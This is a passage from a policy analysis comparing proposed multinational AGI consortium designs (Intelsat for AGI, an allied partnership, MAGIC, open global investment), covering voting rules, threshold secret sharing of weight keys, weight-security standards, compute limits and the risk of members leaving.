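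The answer also varies by ally. With the middle estimates from the last two sections, an excluded ally that starts a frontier program adds about 6 percentage points of risk, including the risk that it spies. Admitting that ally would reduce total risk if d stayed below 6% and membership were certain to stop the program, or if d stayed below about 3% and membership had an even chance of stopping it. An ally that would never build a program adds only about 0.6 points when excluded. To admit such an ally without raising total risk, the project would probably have to keep the ally's engineers away from the training methods and keep the weights out of the ally's data centers.

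## Consortium designs and their shared security rules

A consortium is a project that several states own and govern under one agreement. In principle, it could give allies enough of a stake to drop their own AGI programs without handing each of them the weights and training methods. The published designs differ on how large a stake allies would need. Some would put data centers in the member countries, and others would keep everything at American or neutral sites.

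### Three designs

The most detailed design is William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026 as work in progress. The consortium would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip industry. Other governments and very large companies could buy shares later. One or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would build the models under contract, in data centers spread across the founding countries.

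Belfield's design, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading companies. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter program, in which allies paid different shares of the cost and received different amounts of technology in return. The training clusters would all be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them and vet the staff. Allies would have a right to be consulted but no votes. Belfield ranks such a project as less secure than a purely American one but more secure than a private company.

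*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) contains the oldest and most ambitious plan. MAGIC would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would occupy one isolated, heavily guarded site in a neutral country such as Singapore. Any country, including China, could join. *Taking control* (2023), which sets out the same plan, adds security clearances and regular tests for weaknesses.

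| | Who joins | Who holds the weights | What members give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then any government or very large company that buys in | Data centers in the founding countries, with stored copies locked by a shared key | Frontier training without the project's permission |
| Allied partnership | The United States, democratic allies and companies | American clusters, and perhaps one licensed organization per member | First claim on the newest chips |
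| MAGIC | Any country that signs | One site | All training above a fixed limit |

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that openness may conflict with security. To address this, they propose that many countries join the ban on outside training but only a few take part in the most sensitive research. They also point out that the Manhattan Project kept its purpose secret with about 130,000 workers. The project hid its purpose from the public, but the Soviet Union had several agents at Los Alamos.

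Belfield leaves open whether members would query the finished model on American machines or the project would send the weights to a licensed organization in each country, which would serve local users. The first option resembles the limited membership for which a 1% leak risk per ally seemed reasonable. The second puts a copy of the weights in every member country, so a 5% risk per ally is more realistic.

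### The Intelsat precedent

MacAskill takes his model from Intelsat, the satellite organization that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. In its history of Intelsat, Forethought argues that the case shows a country with a big lead in a strategic technology can have reasons to share it, contrary to a common assumption. The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it chose partners because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and needed other countries to build or allow ground stations.

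The voting rules guaranteed the United States a majority. It started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. On 14 kinds of important decision, however, it also needed the support of partners holding another 12.5%. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days, so the Europeans could not block a decision indefinitely. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

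Speed is another attraction for anyone who thinks AGI is close. The founding agreements came only two years after the American law that began the process. The United States negotiated with a small group first and left the hardest questions for a later treaty. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40%.

Intelsat is a much weaker precedent for keeping secrets. Its members received free access to all its inventions and technical data, which an AGI project could not offer. Armed forces ran their own classified satellites, and American arms export rules kept some military technology from Intelsat. Intelsat shows that allies can govern a valuable technology together, but it never had to guard anything like model weights.

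Intelsat is also a mixed precedent for banning rivals. Its founding agreements banned regional satellite systems, but Europe accepted that ban when it could not have built such a system anyway. By 1973, when France and West Germany were building their Symphonie satellites, the rules included a procedure for setting up regional systems, and regional competitors followed in the 1980s.

In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms and wait for better ones. MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, lasting until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. But an American lead in AGI might grow. Allies that waited until after AGI to renegotiate might have no bargaining power left, so they would have good reason to demand protection from the start.

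### Nine founders and an American majority

In Forethought's proposal, the United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 23% would be for sale, and the remaining 10% would be reserved for cooperative outsiders. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies would have none. The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone.

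Major decisions, including releasing a model's weights, deploying a model and choosing what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. The United States would need five other founders to agree, and the other members could not reach two thirds without the United States. The draft treaty at the end of the proposal mentions only the two-thirds vote. If negotiators copied that text, the allies would lose much of their protection, because the United States would need only about 15% more of the votes, which a few shareholders could supply.

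Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, about 50 times what GPT-4 took, without the project's approval. Approving such runs is not on the list of major decisions, so Washington could license an American company's training run and refuse a Dutch one, which would give the Dutch a reason to regret joining.

Turning away an applicant that is willing to pay and follow the rules counts as a major decision, so Washington could not do it alone, even if the applicant were China, which MacAskill hopes will join. Members would be able to buy the most advanced chips. This openness to China might reduce the danger of a race, but a security official who thinks of proliferation mainly as Chinese access to AGI would see it as a serious flaw.

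MacAskill counts harder information security as a drawback of a consortium relative to a project run by the American government alone. He expects government involvement to improve security compared with regulated private companies. Private companies are the better comparison today because no government project exists. But for an American president who has already decided to build a project and is choosing its members, the relevant comparison is the American-only project.

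### A key in nine parts

Under the proposal's best-known technical safeguard, nobody could decrypt the stored weights unless six of the nine founders agreed. A standard way to arrange this is threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The project would encrypt the weights with a short key and divide only the key.

In a simpler case, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Three people each get a different point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

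To require six people, the project replaces the line with a curve of degree 5. If S is the key and a₁ to a₅ are random numbers, the curve is

f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The first founder gets the number f(1), the second gets f(2), and so on up to f(9). The project then destroys the original key and the random numbers. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so that no one can infer anything about the key from the size of a share.

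Only one curve of degree 5 or less passes through any six given points, so six founders can always recover S. For founders 1 to 6, the calculation is

S = 6f(1) − 15f(2) + 20f(3) − 15f(4) + 6f(5) − f(6)

If founder 6 refuses to take part, the other five can work out everything except the last term. That term is equally likely to be any number below the prime, and each possibility gives a different key. Every key is therefore exactly as likely as it was before the five pooled their shares, so a faster computer wouldn't help them find the right one.

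Dividing the key protects stored weights very well. Suppose each of the nine founders independently has a 10% chance of having whatever it holds stolen. If all nine held complete copies of the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. If six key shares were needed to unlock the weights, the chance would be about 1 in 16,000. The real figure would be higher, because the founders might all buy the same flawed safe, but dividing the key would still greatly reduce the risk.

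If unlocking the weights takes six of the nine founders' key shares, any four founders could keep them locked, and the project would lose the model if four founders lost their shares. Six allies could also unlock the weights without the United States, which Washington would surely reject. The project could fix that by dividing the key into two halves and requiring both. The United States would hold one half, and the other would be split so that any five of the eight allies could recover it.

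### Why a locked file is not enough

A model cannot run while its weights are encrypted. Someone has to decrypt them and load them onto chips, and whoever controls those machines can then try to copy the weights. Training poses the same problem, because the weights are unencrypted when they first appear on the training machines. An American host could secretly keep a copy at that point and then take part in the key ceremony.

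Secret sharing therefore protects backups and shipments much better than it protects a working model. Cryptographers know how to compute on data that remains divided among several parties, but this is far too slow for a frontier model. A more practical approach is a chip that decrypts weights only inside protected memory and proves to outsiders which program it is running, a process called attestation. Researchers from the computer maker HPE were scheduled to discuss attestation by several parties at a July workshop of NIST (2026), the American standards agency. But vendors do not claim that current commercial designs stop physical attacks, and a government that hosts a data center controls the building and the chips and has plenty of time to attack them.

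MacAskill wants the encryption mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. For the same reason, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centers. But a kill switch cannot erase a copy of the model made earlier, and the United States has most of the world's other AI chips to run the copy on. The switches would therefore help more against a sudden takeover than against one that American officials had prepared in secret.

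They also create a security problem, because a hacker who got into the least secure founder's office might be able to halt the project. The stop signal also has to reach data centers that would have no outside network connection under the draft standard for the highest level of security. A one-way receiver could solve most of the connection problem, because it would let a stop signal in without letting model weights out.

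Spreading the data centers across countries is harder to reconcile with secrecy. MacAskill proposes it so that the US government cannot control everything. Belfield proposes keeping the clusters in the United States, which is better for secrecy but leaves allies with little protection if the US government breaks its word. A compromise would keep the newest models at American sites, with allied inspectors permanently present, and let allied sites run only older models. Inspectors could detect unauthorized copying, at least sometimes, without their own countries hosting the newest weights.

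### One security standard

A consortium would need a common measure of how well each site is protected. The usual starting point is a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, which defines five security levels for model weights. The report considers 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, one co-author's company.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
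|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Organized cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached SL3. An AGI project would need SL5.

Several groups have since begun to turn the levels into detailed requirements. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues builds on NIST's catalog of security controls. Its 43 controls concentrate on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to prepare. The July workshop's program also included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a data center framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) was open for public comment until late September.

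All of these are American, and in the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described the SL5 group's work as being for American laboratories. Europe has its own specification, written by the standards body ETSI. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, it covers areas such as access control, auditing and incident response, and forbids remote access to the most powerful accounts. These rules are sensible for ordinary data centers, but a consortium would also need rules for resisting a foreign intelligence service. Allies would probably have to adopt an American standard they had little part in writing, or delay the project to negotiate a new one.

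Training methods need their own standard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five further levels for them. The central principle is compartmentation, which means giving people only the information their task requires. From the third level up, a developer would formally classify its secrets and separate the teams that know them. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures would take years and require government help.

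In a consortium, compartmentation can also keep each member government from learning how to build the whole system. For example, a Japanese engineer could work on data and a German one on chips. But a researcher who cannot see a neighboring team's work may miss the cause of a fault. Los Alamos let its scientists talk across groups for that reason, which helped Klaus Fuchs gather secrets for the Soviet Union.

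The governing board would be a difficult case because ministers who vote on whether to deploy a model need to know what it can do and how it failed its tests, and a briefing on its abilities would be useful to a spy. The board could govern fairly well if it received test results but not training methods.

### Vetting, inspection and penalties

Under joint vetting, the project rather than each government would decide whom to admit. Many American secure sites accept only citizens, and a consortium would have to replace that rule with checks that all members trusted. A British applicant's file might have to go to a panel with American and Japanese members. Governments dislike sharing such files, which include details of their citizens' debts and love affairs, and the combined archive would be a valuable target for foreign spies looking for people to blackmail.

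Treaty organizations often give their staff some immunity from national courts, which would be dangerous in a consortium whose staff handle AGI secrets. Under MacAskill's design, the consortium would hire a company to do the work, which largely avoids this problem because the company's employees would not have that immunity.

Urenco's main failure was that each government applied the common rules by itself, and the remedy is inspection by the consortium. Its inspectors would need the right to enter any site without warning, including subcontractors' offices, and to report directly to every member. They should not need access to the weights or the methods, because they can check doors, logs and visitor lists without knowing how the model works.

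Enforcement is much easier against an ally than against the United States, as the table shows for MacAskill's design.

| Rule | Against an ally | Against the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Security standard | The project withholds new weights from a site that fails inspection | Four founders refuse to unlock stored weights, though American sites may have running copies |
| Vetting | The project bars a person, but only the ally can prosecute | Allies mostly have to trust American checks |
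| Compartmentation | The contractor closes accounts and removes staff | The contractor is probably American and answers to American courts |
| No outside training | Washington cuts off chips and cloud services | Allies withhold chipmaking machines, which takes years to hurt |
| Formal penalties | Two thirds of votes and six founders | Impossible without American votes |

Penalties would be awkward even against allies. The Netherlands and Japan are founders because the project needs their machines and materials, so punishing the Netherlands by ending all AI trade with it would hurt the project's own chip supply.

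American immunity from punishment damages allies' trust. An ally that knows Washington can ignore the rules may want its own program as insurance, and membership would then have failed in its main purpose of preventing such programs. The immunity does not directly increase leaks from allied sites, and an American site could leak whether or not allies are included.

### The promise to stop training

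The central bargain in MacAskill's design gives members a share of the project in return for ending their frontier model training elsewhere. Ending that training reduces the number of parallel programs in the earlier formulas. Belfield seeks the same result without a ban, by having the newest chips sold first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Companies would get those chips after the partnership had moved on to the next generation.

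A large violation would be hard for most allies to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a big training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10²⁷ operations would take about 290,000 H100s 100 days. If Europe has around a million H100s, the run would use more than a quarter of them. It would also draw about 300 megawatts, the suppliers would know where the chips had gone, and hundreds of engineers would have to keep the secret.

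American cheating would be easier to hide, because the same run would take only about 6% of the chips that Epoch AI attributes to Google. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a chip registry and a requirement that cloud companies report large jobs, which the companies already track for billing and other routine purposes. Belfield describes another check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to random chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. These methods work only if the United States lets another party run them inside American data centers.

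A member could also stay under the limit. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed every eight months, then in two years a run of about 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations, which takes about 36,000 H100s 100 days, could match what 10²⁷ achieves today. Engineers who had learned the project's own methods could do it sooner. The project could lower the limit, as both MacAskill and the MAGIC plan envisage, but that would gradually outlaw ordinary research. The rule would also have to count all the training a model has received, or a member could split one large run into ten small ones.

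The draft treaty's limit on computation for a single model would not restrict the European Future AI Initiative, the closest thing to a new allied program. On H100s, the chip time the initiative plans to use in a year comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, a seventh of that limit. Its members could join the consortium, keep the laboratory and continue publishing its methods without breaking any promise.

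Most of the frontier programs that such a ban would end are American. The president would have to stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from training on their own, or hire them. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders first. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that this might allow the government to take so much computing power that nobody else could do a frontier training run. Whether it could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed.

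Ending those programs could reduce leaks a good deal, but the United States could merge its companies without admitting any allies, so this benefit is not a reason to include them.

The relevant benefit of membership depends on how many allied programs it ends. Under the middle estimates for parallel programs and spying, excluding eight allies gives a total proliferation risk of about 23%. The table shows how low each member's leak risk must be for a consortium of the same eight to have a lower total risk.

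| Parallel programs that membership ends | Highest leak risk per member at which a consortium is safer |
|---|---|
| Both | about 2% |
| One of two | about 1.3% |
| Neither | about 0.6% |

Belfield's version could plausibly meet the first two limits if allies only queried the model and sent a few engineers. But it gives them no vote, and so less reason to give up their own programs. MacAskill's version gives them a better reason, but it puts data centers in every founding country, so it would probably exceed 2% per member until SL5 defenses exist. A partnership without the United States, like the one in the Blueprint, would face the same conflict between reassuring members and limiting what they hold.

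### After a member leaves

A member that joined sincerely might leave five years later under a new government. Belfield treats the freedom to leave as one of the allies' main sources of influence, since they would have no votes. MacAskill's draft treaty sets no terms for leaving.

A departing member could be more dangerous than an ally that never joined. Its engineers would know current methods, as the British did after Los Alamos. Under MacAskill's design, it might also have one of the project's data centers in its territory, running a frontier model. It could seize the data center, and the other members could do little about it short of sabotage or force.

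If the breakaway program had a 30% chance of leaking, and a 90% chance that what leaked was new to the thief, it would add 27 percentage points of risk, compared with about 5 for a typical program provoked by exclusion. With these figures, admitting a member that is more than about 20% likely to leave and build alone adds more risk than provoking the weaker program, even before counting leaks during its membership.

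The project could reduce the risk from a departing member by requiring long notice and cutting off the member's access to secrets on the first day of the notice period. The remaining founders could generate a new key and new shares, then destroy the old ones. MAGIC's scientists would sign agreements not to do similar work elsewhere, but a government that left the consortium could tell its own courts to ignore those agreements.

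Controlling chips would be a better safeguard than controlling people. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after all the parties had approved it cryptographically. A seized data center would then be of little use for training, although it might still run the model it already had. Today's frontier chips lack this feature, and engineers would need years to add it. Until then, it is safest to keep the newest chips and weights away from any member that might plausibly leave.

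### Ownership without secrets

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different arrangement in 2025, called open global investment. One or more companies, probably American, would build AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. A single foreign country might own up to 20% of a company. The company could reserve shares with far more votes for founders or for citizens of countries that accepted common rules on AI. The American government would regulate the companies and vet their staff, but promise not to nationalize them or force foreign owners to sell.

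Foreign shareholders would get money and some influence without seeing the weights, just as a pension fund can own part of a drug company without knowing how to make the drug. The added leak risk per ally should therefore be far below 1%. It wouldn't be zero, because public companies have to disclose a good deal to investors, and a government with 20% of the shares might ask for a private briefing. Bostrom also suggests putting some data centers abroad, where security allows, to make the company harder for Washington to seize. That would bring back much of the risk that foreign shareholding otherwise avoids.

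The weakness of shared ownership is that it gives an ally little reason to stop its own program, and the basic model does not ban outside training. Bostrom acknowledges that owning shares would not be enough to make America's rivals abandon their own efforts, though it might make those efforts less urgent. Allies have less to fear from Washington than rivals do, but owning shares would not relieve their fear of a cutoff, because the American government could restrict the company's foreign sales regardless of who owned it. For example, receiving dividends would not have restored Europeans' access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

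Even so, foreign ownership compares fairly well with a consortium on leaks. If it prevents neither of the two parallel programs, adds almost nothing to the attack surface, and removes half of the extra spying that exclusion would cause, the total risk is about 21% under the middle estimates. A consortium of eight allies that each add 1% also has a total risk of about 21% if it ends only one of the two programs. The consortium is safer only if it persuades both allies to stop, which lowers its risk to about 17%.

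Washington could also offer shares first and membership later. If foreign owners wanted a vote on AGI more than a dividend, a treaty could still follow, and in the meantime no allied engineer would have learned anything that a government could use in its own project.
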